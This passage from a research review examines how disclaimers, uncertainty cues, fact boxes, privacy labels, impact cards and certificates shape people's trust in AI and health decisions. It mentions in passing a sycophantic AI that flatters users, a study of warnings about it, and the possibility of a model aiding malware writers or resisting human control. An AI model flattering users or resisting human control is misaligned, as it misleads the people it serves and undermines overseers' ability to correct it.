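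On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.13 with the disclaimer alone and 2.73 with cards. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who read cards trusted AI less than the average person in the disclaimer group. The card group also thought AI was less competent and less honest, and they were less willing to follow its advice or give it personal information.

Confidence averaged 3.85 with cards and 3.97 with the disclaimer, although the researchers had predicted that cards would raise it. The confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.35 to 0.07, so a worthwhile increase is unlikely. The written comments may explain this result, because many participants concluded that they should verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how.

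Explaining how language models work may have lowered trust slightly, but this result is less clear. The main test narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071), while a supplementary test just reached it. The explanation had no detectable effect on confidence, so developers have little reason so far to lengthen a notice by including it.

### Which tasks and which people

Zhou and colleagues also asked people how comfortable they would be using AI, and using ordinary web search, for five health tasks. The table shows how much the cards changed people's preference for AI over search.

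| Task | Change in preference for AI (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with an impairment or long-term condition | −0.30 | Yes |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | Yes |
| Therapeutic support for mental health | −0.25 | Narrowly not |
| Advice on a healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | No |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | No |

Companionship was the only task for which people preferred AI to search in all five groups. The researchers suggest that people value a companion for being available and not judging them, and that a warning about wrong answers does little to change this. The result may also reflect the choice of alternative, since people don't expect companionship from a search engine. They might have answered differently if the alternative had been a friend or a helpline. Still, someone who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness may need a warning about dependence more than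 one about accuracy.

The effects also varied with AI literacy, which the researchers measured with two quiz questions, one about what a language model is and one about how to treat the information it gives. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those with the lowest scores trusted AI most and felt surest about when to rely on it. The cards lowered trust most among low scorers, bringing it closer to that of high scorers. They raised confidence about when to rely on AI only among high scorers, and lowered it among people who said they don't much enjoy analytical thinking.

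People therefore reacted differently even though the average did not change. Some of the drops in confidence may be improvements, because someone who knows little about language models but feels certain when to trust them probably should feel less certain. However, these analyses were exploratory, and only the link between AI literacy and confidence is strong enough to remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

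### Weaknesses of the card experiment

The main comparison may exaggerate the case for cards because the disclaimer group skipped the card exercise. The other participants read one failure after another, rated the importance of each and wrote down their thoughts, so they could guess what the researchers were interested in. Some of the drop in trust may come from the exercise rather than the information. A group that rated cards about an unrelated subject would have made a fairer comparison. The comparison between the health-specific and general groups is sounder because both did the exercise, though their cards came from different lists of risks and may have differed in how alarming they were.

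The cards also showed only failures, so the experiment can't establish whether the cards inform people or simply alarm them. One participant, who wrote that AI "can not be trusted", had understood the warning but perhaps concluded more than the evidence supports. Another misread an example about privacy and concluded that the chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records.

All the outcomes are ratings that people gave straight after a single exposure. Nobody had to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Because every group had either cards or the disclaimer, the experiment also can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect compared with nothing at all. (One of the researchers sits on an OpenAI advisory council on well-being.)

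### What a general loss of trust costs

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 90 are right. A user who accepts all of them accepts 10 wrong answers. A warning then makes her reject 30 answers, but she can't tell which are wrong, so she in effect picks them at random. On average, she rejects 3 wrong answers and 27 right ones.

Suppose instead that the chatbot marks 12 answers as doubtful and 8 of them are wrong. If she rejects only those 12, she avoids 8 errors but loses 4 right answers. If she checks the 12 and every check gives the correct result, she avoids the 8 errors without losing any right answers.

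| What the user does | Errors taken in | Right answers lost | Answers handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects 30 at random | 7 | 27 | 66 |
| Rejects the 12 marked as doubtful | 2 | 4 | 94 |
| Checks the 12 marked as doubtful | 2 | 0 | 98 |

Users who reject answers at random lose nine right answers for every error they avoid. That could be worthwhile for doses of medicine, if the user can get the same information from a pharmacist, but it isn't for recipes or film trivia.

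*The Decision to Verify* (2026) analysed data from a real task in which people answered questions with a chatbot's help. People who trusted the chatbot more, or who were more familiar with such systems, answered less accurately when it was wrong and more accurately when it was right. This is why a uniform change in trust helps in some cases and hurts in others.

### Do general warnings change what people do?

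*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to chatbots run by companies, hospitals and other organisations. It separates three things that researchers often confuse: whether people suspect an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether it influences their decision. Nearly all the studies measured influence, but few measured suspicion or checking directly. General warnings are among the easiest interventions to introduce, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review.

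One reviewed experiment tested a warning almost identical to the notice under ChatGPT. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, in favour of the other. Half the students also saw a prominent warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it.

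The evidence is weaker than the title implies. The confidence interval includes effects ranging from roughly halving the odds that students changed their minds to more than doubling them. The students also gave the AI's advice little weight to begin with, which left little room for a warning to reduce it. Kıyak and colleagues designed each case to fit both diagnoses, so changing one's mind was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a warning helps people reject bad advice in particular.

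*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) did measure that, and its results are more favourable to disclaimers. The researchers asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from an American law-school entrance test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had arranged to be right or wrong, and answered again. They received a bonus for correct answers. One group saw plain advice. A second group's advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information" and adapt it to the problem. A third group saw the model's most uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth had to work out the answer from an argument that never stated it.

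On the logic questions, only the reminder significantly improved the balance between using right advice and using wrong advice. The first two columns below give the rates for people whose own answer had differed from the advice. The last two apply those rates to 100 such cases.

| Advice | Followed when right | Rejected when wrong | Handled well if 50 of 100 are right | Handled well if 90 of 100 are right |
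|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55 | 64 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64 | 70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57 | 53 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting looks slightly helpful when half the advice is wrong, as in the experiment, but harmful when only a tenth is wrong. The calculation assumes that people would follow advice at the same rates in both cases, though they might not once they learned how reliable it was. Even so, the result suggests that researchers who test a warning with an unusually bad chatbot may overestimate its value for a good one.

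The evidence that the reminder worked is weak. It comes from two logic questions, the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and the reminder did not significantly improve the same balance for the jars. Bo and colleagues also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people could "verify" only by thinking again. Thinking again may work better for a logic puzzle, where a careful reader can find the flaw, than for a question about drug interactions.

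Disclaimers might also backfire by making people trust the AI more. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes an exploratory survey in which 52 people rated short passages of advice, with disclaimers in various positions or none. One participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased confidence in it. This reaction is plausible, since people often trust someone who admits to faults, but the evidence for it is a handful of comments. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. Those ratings are also hard to interpret, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as those who saw one.

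### Notices that people stop seeing

People in these experiments saw a warning only a few times, whereas a regular user sees the same line under every conversation for months. Psychologists call it habituation when a response to a repeated stimulus fades. The best evidence on warnings comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as the same warnings kept appearing over a working week, and found that attention to the warnings declined. In a three-week field experiment with mobile app warnings, people heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

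No comparable study seems to have followed readers of an AI disclaimer over time, but the conditions favor habituation. The notice looks the same whether the question is about a film or an overdose, and ignoring it usually does no harm. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of their reminder may not last, and suggest showing warnings only when errors are especially likely.

Developers seem to have cut back on medical warnings. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that put 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to AI models from about 15 developers. Only about 1 per cent of outputs from 2025 included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Suggesting a visit to a doctor did not count. Users therefore mainly see the standing notice, the kind of warning they are most likely to stop noticing.

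People react to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Users can spot a faulty diagram at a glance, but a false statement about a drug looks the same as a true one, so experience with a chatbot may teach them little about its least visible errors.

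There is still a case for keeping the standing notice, because it costs almost nothing and, as Kelley and colleagues point out, new users may need it. But having a notice is a poor reason to do nothing more, because a company may remain responsible for what its chatbot tells people. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

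### When the doubt concerns one answer

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer, which, unlike a standing notice, gives users a reason to treat that answer differently from others. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

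Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people would use a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. They used the answer 96 per cent of the time after "I am certain it's", 68 per cent after "I'm fairly sure it's", 52 per cent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and never after "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 ratings and the exact order is unreliable. But the range is very wide, and a developer who trains a model to sound confident will affect how much people rely on it.

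Expressions of uncertainty help only if they match the model's chance of being right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people and three language models. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer. Participants saw the answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. With ordinary explanations, participants overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

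Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations in language of low, medium or high confidence. When the language matched the model's measured confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The standing disclaimer can't help people calibrate their judgement in this way because it is the same for every answer. However, the researchers chose questions so that the models' confidence would vary widely, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Doubtful answers would be rarer in ordinary use. Also, when a model is confident but wrong, matching its language to its confidence makes the error more persuasive.

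Other additions can help people check answers rather than just doubt them. In a 2025 experiment that Blanchard and colleagues summarise, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. An explanation may only make an answer feel complete, whereas a source makes it easier to check. In another study in their review, people detected more errors after reading descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. One such description would be "This chatbot often misreads handwritten prescriptions." It would also respond to those of Kelley and colleagues' respondents who asked which answers are less reliable.

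Experts need such cues too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about their cases than those who received error-free suggestions. The course did not fully protect them, but the trial can't show whether it helped because all the physicians had taken it.

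In the field study *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on individual answers in everyday use. They built a browser extension in which a second language model reviews each answer from ChatGPT or Claude and marks possible problems, such as invented facts, overconfidence or flattery. For the first week, 45 frequent users chatted while the extension recorded these problems without showing them. In the second week, it showed the warnings.

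Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Their behaviour changed much less. They questioned, corrected or asked for evidence about 8.7 per cent of the problem answers in the first week and 10.8 per cent in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures cover only the next message to the chatbot, so they would miss someone who checked another website. But participants also reported doing less of several kinds of checking while the extension was on, although only one of these declines was significant. One said it made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". If others felt the same, any error the extension missed would have become more dangerous.

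The extension also gave too many warnings to single out the doubtful answers. In the second week, it marked 44 per cent of all answers. If 44 of every 100 answers carry a warning and 10 are factually wrong, at least 34 of the warnings are on factually correct answers, even if the extension catches every error. Some of those warnings may be justified for other reasons, such as flattery, but a user who is checking facts will usually find nothing wrong and may sensibly stop checking. A developer can reduce the number of warnings by marking only the most doubtful answers, but the extension will then miss more errors. The right threshold depends on the stakes, so a chatbot should give warnings more readily for a question about a child's dose of medicine than for one about a film.

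## Experiments on cards, fact boxes and labels

A warning beside a chatbot's answer has room for only a few words, while a frontier system card can fill more than 200 pages. Developers could also publish something in between, such as a one-page card, a table of benefits and harms, or a certificate from an outside body. The best evidence on such formats comes from medicine, where researchers have tested whether a single table helps people choose the better of two drugs.

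### The drug facts box

Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, report that only 13 per cent of the American magazine drug advertisements they analysed gave any data on benefits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, publishes the missing data, but in reviews that are typically hundreds of pages long and badly organised. Schwartz and Woloshin condensed these reviews into a one-page table, the drug facts box. It gives the absolute rate of each benefit and side effect among people who took the drug and people who didn't.

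The fact box for the sleeping pill Lunesta is a simple example. According to WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*, people who took the pill fell asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 for those who took a sugar pill, and slept 37 minutes longer. Patients will disagree about whether this is worth the side effects, and the box lets each of them decide.

In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch tested drug facts boxes in two randomised trials with American adults aged 35 to 70. Everyone received advertisements for two drugs. The control group's advertisements came with the usual small-print summary, and the other group's came with a facts box instead. In one trial, 231 people judged two heartburn drugs, one much more effective than the other. In the second, 219 people judged two drugs that help prevent heart attacks.

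With the boxes, 70 per cent of participants recognised that one heartburn drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8 per cent of the control group, according to Dartmouth Medicine, a magazine from the researchers' own medical school. WNYC reports that 68 per cent picked the better drug with the boxes and about 30 per cent without them. In the second trial, 72 per cent of the box group could state how much one drug reduced the risk, compared with 9 per cent of the control group. Most of the control group overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

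Few experiments on risk formats have tested a choice that had a better answer, which makes these results unusually valuable. But the two groups differed in what they knew as well as in how they saw it. In a passage that HCPLive quotes, the researchers note that without the data, "most control participants made the wrong choice". The trials therefore show that giving people the numbers works much better than withholding them, which is a different claim from saying that a table works better than a paragraph. (By 2013, Schwartz and Woloshin were also co-founders and shareholders of a company, Informulary.)

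### The same facts in a table and in text

Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested the effect of format alone. They randomly assigned 2,305 British adults to read about antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older people, in either a fact box or paragraphs with the same information. Participants then answered 12 questions with the information still in front of them. Those who read the box got 79.6 per cent right, compared with 69.7 per cent for those who read the paragraphs (d = 0.39). The box seemed to help at every level of education and numeracy.

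A table helps, but a gain of 10 percentage points is far smaller than the 62-point gap between the groups in the heartburn trial. The questions differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of that gap probably came from including the numbers. If an AI developer leaves out a failure rate, a better layout can't make up for it.

The box had almost no effect on whether people would recommend the treatment to a relative (63 per cent with the box, 61 per cent with text) or on how much they trusted the information. This is what one would hope for from a format that informs without persuading. But the trial can't show whether fact boxes improve decisions, because Brick and colleagues deliberately chose treatments with no clear best option.

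Participants retained little of the knowledge. When they answered from memory about six weeks later, readers of the box got 29.8 per cent right and readers of the text got 27.7 per cent. A card that users see once, when they sign up for a chatbot, would probably do little to inform a decision two months later.

About 8 per cent of the participants who left a comment wanted a larger study, apparently because they took "out of 100" to be the number of people studied. A developer who writes that a model failed in "31 of every 1,000" scenarios should therefore also state the total number of scenarios tested.

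Earlier research on fact boxes is weaker than its results suggest. Brick and colleagues point out that every previous experiment favoured the box, that most used convenience samples (whoever was easy to recruit), and that none specified its statistical tests in advance. Some disappointing results may never have been published. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, a 2023 pilot trial, mentions a guideline on health information that found only two small randomised trials of fact boxes and so made no clear recommendation.

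Fact boxes may be particularly useful for showing how much harm a product adds. A leaflet that gives only the rate of headaches among people taking a drug doesn't show how many would have had a headache anyway. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, a randomised survey from 2018, compared standard leaflets with three alternatives, including fact boxes, and found that people understood side effects better with the alternatives. A fact box has one column for people who use the product and one for people who don't. In AI terms, the first column shows the absolute risk, and the difference between the columns shows the marginal risk, which is the risk the product adds.

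### Explaining what is not known

The numbers in a fact box can make weak evidence look strong. Medical Xpress (2011) describes a trial of short explanations meant to prevent this. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one of which was approved only because of its effect on a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, lower cholesterol is used in place of fewer heart attacks. Participants also chose between two heartburn drugs, one of which was newer and had a shorter safety record.

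When people were given an explanation of the uncertainty, the share choosing the less uncertain cholesterol drug rose from 59 to 71 per cent, and the share choosing the less uncertain heartburn drug rose from 34 to 53 per cent. Adding advice about what to do did not change these figures, so people could act on the uncertainty without instructions.

This is encouraging for AI disclosures, because most AI test results are surrogate outcomes too. For example, a low rate of misbehaviour in a simulated office stands in for safe behaviour in real offices. Below a result like this, a developer could add the sentence "Good results in simulations do not always mean good behaviour in real use." Nobody appears to have tested whether such a sentence works as well for AI as it did for cholesterol.

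US law requires a Drug Facts Label on nonprescription medicines. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, conclude that the label's format is consistent and comprehensible, but that people have difficulty when they must combine several pieces of information. The label also adapts poorly to the needs of older people and those with low literacy. A small table may likewise not be enough for people deciding whether to rely on an AI system, since they often have to combine the error rate, the stakes and the chance of catching a mistake.

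### Privacy labels and whether they are true

Privacy labels began in research, and app stores now offer a test of what happens when companies fill them in themselves. *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley, Cesca and colleagues, 2010) compared standardised formats, including tables modelled on nutrition labels, with ordinary privacy policies. The 764 participants found information faster and more accurately with the standardised formats. *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh, 2013) tested a short "Privacy Facts" display on the page where people choose an app. In an online experiment with 366 people, the display led them towards apps that requested fewer permissions.

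Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and developers fill them in. These labels work less well than the research versions. Zhang, Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022) and found that unfamiliar terms and a confusing structure led people to misunderstand the labels.

Many of the labels are also wrong. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch, Wessels and colleagues recorded the data that 1,687 iPhone apps sent over the internet and compared it with the apps' labels. At least 276 of the apps, or 16 per cent, transmitted data not declared on their labels. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers opened the apps but did not use them. Some of the errors may be honest mistakes. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022), Tianshi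 Li, Reiman and colleagues watched 12 developers fill in labels for their own apps and found that the developers had trouble doing it correctly.

The early experiments could not have revealed this problem because they tested whether people understood the labels, not whether the labels were accurate. A false label may mislead people more if it is clear, because they will understand it and act on it. AI developers also report mostly on themselves, and a claim on a card such as "We do not train on your conversations" is much harder for an outsider to check than the data an app sends. A simple card therefore needs outside checks at least as much as a long report does.

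### A one-page card for AI systems

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest tests of a short risk document for AI. The researchers developed the card with 12 people in focus groups. The top of the card gives the AI system's purpose and its risk level under the European Union's AI Act. The rest lists the system's benefits, its risks and the measures against them, the data and models it uses, and ways to report a problem. Checkboxes show which groups of people each risk still affects after those measures, but the card doesn't show how large the remaining risk is.

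The researchers then recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each person wrote two emails, one after reading a card and one after reading a full impact assessment report. One email was about a hypothetical supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces, and the other about hypothetical cameras that read number plates in the supermarket's car park. The developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against the system. The members of the public wrote to the operator to ask for the system's removal or to express thanks. Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5.

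| Readers | Quality with report | Quality with card | Arguments per email (report, card) | Average time (report, card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 2.6, 3.5 | 7 min 40 s, 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 3.0, 3.3 | 9 min 55 s, 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 1.6, 2.3 | 6 min 34 s, 5 min 26 s |

These differences are large, with a d of about 1.3 for developers, 1.2 for compliance experts and 0.9 for the public. Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails, on average, than developers and compliance experts who had the report. The card also scored higher for usability in all three groups, and 70 per cent of the public preferred it.

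The scoring probably favoured the card, however. The two raters belonged to the team that designed it, and under their criteria, emails scored higher if they covered risks, benefits, data and the measures against each risk, which are also the card's headings. Someone who worked through the card in order would therefore write an email that scored well, while someone with the report first had to find the same material in long passages of prose. The raters are unlikely to have favoured the card deliberately, because they did not know which document a participant had read and they agreed on 85 per cent of the scores.

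A well-argued email also doesn't show that its writer judged the risk accurately. Participants could recommend or oppose either system, and a persuasive case for a dangerous one could earn full marks. The researchers could have tested judgement by describing strong safeguards on some cards and weak ones on others, then comparing how worried readers were.

The card's design has weaknesses for communicating residual risk. It has no section for how sure the developer is, and its brevity could make an assessment look more settled than it is. Its colour scale uses dark orange for high risk and yellow for limited risk, even though Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people often can't tell whether orange or yellow means more danger. One participant complained that a filled-in box "without explaining what it meant was not useful". The researchers don't regard the card as a replacement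 for a detailed report, and they put a code on it that links to the full version.

### Shorter cards, generated reports and an atlas

A shorter document can make some readers suspicious. In *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card* (2023), Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues showed nonexperts short and long versions of a model card. According to a summary by Bogucka and colleagues, participants found the short version easier to understand and interpret, but it made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. One developer in the Impact Assessment Card study similarly wrote that the card was so simple that "there may be something missing".

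The loss of trust is hard to interpret without knowing how trustworthy the AI was. If people were impressed by the long card mainly because it was long, the short one may have removed unwarranted trust. If people thought the short card was meant to hide something, a link to the full document might restore their trust, which would be justified if the document contained the evidence.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, tried to improve the contents as well as the layout. Their system searches existing model cards and reports of real incidents for risks relevant to a model, then uses a language model to draft a report that sorts the risks by use and suggests how to address each. In a first study, 74 per cent of 50 developers preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card. In a second, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals used RiskRAG reports or ordinary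 model cards to choose between two similar models for a task in the media industry. With RiskRAG, participants gave better reasons for their choice and were more cautious.

The second study is more informative because it involved a choice rather than just a preference. But greater caution is an improvement only if the models warranted it. The drafts may also omit dangers that neither developers nor journalists have written about. Rao and colleagues intend the system to assist developers, who would still have to check each report.

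The evidence for the Atlas of AI Risks, the interactive map of uses of facial recognition, consists almost entirely of participants' ratings. Of those who used the atlas, 53 per cent agreed that it had helped them understand both risks and benefits, compared with 32 per cent of those who used an existing visualisation. Participants also wrote emails to policymakers about which uses to stop or approve, one before using their tool and one after, but Bogucka and colleagues did not score them. Comparing each participant's two emails would have been a better test than asking whether the tool had helped.

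The atlas and card studies, which share three researchers, also interpret time in opposite ways. People spent longer with the atlas than with the other tool, which the researchers counted as engagement, but less time on the task with the card than with the report, which they counted as efficiency. Either interpretation may be right, but researchers can't tell from reading time whether a format works unless they also measure what people learned in that time.

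### Trust labels and certificates

Certificates require the least reading, because an outside body assesses a system and users see only a label. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports a survey of 302 people in which labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports similar gains, but also that labels lowered trust in systems without one. This loss of trust could be unfair to small developers who have a safe product but can't afford an audit.

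Other studies have found no such gain. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) summarises work by Wischnewski and colleagues, who found that seals did not generally raise trust in AI systems. They suggest that labels have the most effect on moderately trustworthy systems. People in their study did trust a system more if they trusted the institution behind the seal. Such trust may be rare in the United States, where most people have little confidence in either AI companies or government regulation of AI.

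Higher trust is an improvement only if the system is good enough to warrant it, so researchers have to vary the system's quality. *Certified But Imperfect* did this in an online experiment with 644 people, who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable.

According to *Certified But Imperfect*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of the study, certification raised average trust before use from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. After people used the system, its reliability mattered far more than the certificate. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and that disappointment lowered their trust. Zhou and colleagues likewise describe the certificate as an initial cue whose effects depend on people's experience with the system.

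The certificate also seemed to help people rely on the unreliable system appropriately. But this result is based on how often they followed the system's correct advice, and lower vigilance could make them worse at rejecting its wrong advice.

Experience corrected the effect of the certificate because users could see how well the system performed. They can't learn about most serious residual risks this way. Someone may use a chatbot every day for years without learning whether it helps criminals write malicious software or would resist human control in an emergency. For these risks, the early rise in trust and fall in vigilance could last indefinitely.

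People may also assume that a certificate covers more than it does. In the trial that Medical Xpress describes, a quarter of participants believed that the FDA approves only drugs without serious side effects, and more than a third believed that it approves only "extremely effective" ones. Similarly, users might take a data security certificate as a guarantee of accurate answers. To prevent this, the label could say what was and wasn't checked, for example "Checked for data security in May 2026. Accuracy not checked."

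Warning labels have similar limits. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Participants saw no label, a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

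The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings slightly lowered trust in the system's morals (d of −0.18 and −0.16) and in its performance (−0.11 for both), and made people a little less likely to return to it. They did not make people feel less understood or cared for, and had little effect on how much the system's advice influenced them. People can evidently accept that a system flatters them and still largely follow its advice. Measuring attitudes alone would have overstated how useful the warnings were.

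### What the studies tested

The last column of this table shows whether each study tested people's judgement or only their understanding and attitudes.

| Format | Readers | Outcome measured | Result | Was judgement tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug facts box instead of small print (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch) | 450 US adults in two trials | Knowledge and choice of drug | 68 per cent chose the better heartburn drug, compared with about 30 per cent | Yes |
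| Fact box instead of the same facts in text (Brick and colleagues) | 2,305 UK adults | Comprehension, decisions, trust | 80 per cent correct, compared with 70; decisions and trust unchanged | No, since neither choice was clearly better |
| Privacy Facts display (Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh) | 366 people online | Choice of app | More choices of apps with fewer permissions | Partly; fewer permissions may not mean a better app |
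| Impact Assessment Card instead of a report (Bogucka and colleagues) | 130 professionals, 105 members of the public | Quality of an email, time, preference | Better emails in less time | No |
| Short model card instead of a long one (Bracamonte and colleagues) | Nonexperts | Perceived clarity and trustworthiness | Clearer, but AI seemed slightly less trustworthy | No |
| RiskRAG report instead of a model card (Rao and colleagues) | 115 developers, designers and media professionals | Choice between two models and reasons for it | Better reasons, more caution | Partly; the caution may not have been justified |
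| Atlas of AI Risks instead of another visualisation (Bogucka and colleagues) | 140 US adults | Ratings and time spent | Higher ratings, more time | No |
| Certification label (Scharowski et al.) | 302 people | Trust and willingness to use AI | Both rose | No |
| Certificate on a reliable or unreliable system (OwnYourAI) | 644 people | Trust, vigilance, reliance | More trust and less vigilance before use; more use of correct advice | Partly; the reported gain concerns correct advice only |
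| Warning about sycophancy (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*) | 2,610 people | Views of the AI and influence of its advice | Slightly worse views, little change in influence | Partly; less influence is better only if the advice is bad |

The strongest evidence that a format improves decisions comes from studies of drug information. Most of the AI studies measured what people thought of a document or a system, and only the certificate experiment compared people's behaviour with an AI system's actual reliability.

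### From a single use to a general-purpose system

The finding that people understand a table better than a paragraph probably carries over to AI. It held for two quite different treatments and at all levels of education, and reading a number from a row is the same task outside medicine. It is much less certain that a fact box would improve decisions about AI, because the drug facts box depends on conditions that general-purpose systems rarely meet.

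One requirement for a card or fact box is a defined use. Schwartz and Woloshin make a separate box for each condition a drug treats, and the two systems in the Impact Assessment Card study each had one job in a supermarket. A general-purpose chatbot has no defined list of uses. The Atlas of AI Risks found 138 uses for facial recognition alone, and a chatbot that can write, code, advise and act on a user's behalf has far more. A single card would have to average the risks of uses as different as asking for a recipe and asking about an overdose, while a separate card for each use would make the set as unmanageable as a long report.

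A developer could still make fact boxes for a few common or dangerous uses. This example is for parents who ask about a child's dose of medicine, and its numbers are invented.

| Of every 1,000 questions about a child's dose | Parent uses the leaflet | Parent uses the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right dose | 985 | 940 |
| Dose too low | 9 | 12 |
| Dose too high | 6 | 8 |
| No dose given | 0 | 40 |

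A parent can see that the leaflet is the better choice and that the chatbot's main fault is often giving no dose. An official can see that 8 in 1,000 chatbot answers would lead to an overdose, only 2 more than with the leaflet. To produce such a box, the developer would need to test the chatbot on realistic questions and give the leaflet to a comparable group of parents. Few developers publish such evidence, though nothing about the technology prevents them from collecting it.

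Drugs also stay the same, but a chatbot can change overnight when its developer replaces the model or adjusts a filter. A fact box would need a date and version number, and the developer would have to repeat the tests after important changes. With frequent releases, an old box could soon be as misleading as an inaccurate privacy label.

AI also differs from a drug in who bears the harm. A patient who takes a sleeping pill gets both the extra sleep and the side effects, so she can weigh one against the other. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients gain nothing from the model and never had a choice. A box could list this risk, but its reader would be weighing a benefit to herself against harm to strangers. That is closer to a policy decision, and Brick and colleagues caution that there is too little evidence to advise confidently on how to present policy options. They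 cite a review that found four difficulties, all of which also apply to frontier AI: effects that vary widely between people, outcomes that have no common measure, long timescales and large uncertainties.

For the most severe risks, the main cells of the box would be empty, because there are no trials of catastrophes. An empty cell can still be informative if the developer must keep the row. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, includes a box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The benefits row shows that the drug's two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. An advertisement could have left this out. An AI card with a required row for loss of human control might read, "No reliable estimate. We have tested for warning signs only in simulations."

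Someone has to decide which rows are compulsory, and a developer that chooses its own can leave out the embarrassing ones. Schwartz and Woloshin faced the same problem when choosing which trials and outcomes to include in a box. They wrote a handbook so that others could see and repeat their choices, had FDA reviewers draft boxes with it, and revised it after the reviewers' comments. AI has no equivalent yet, but a regulator or standards body could write one for a few common uses, such as health questions, and test it on readers before asking developers to adopt it.

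## What regulators receive and how officials judge risk evidence

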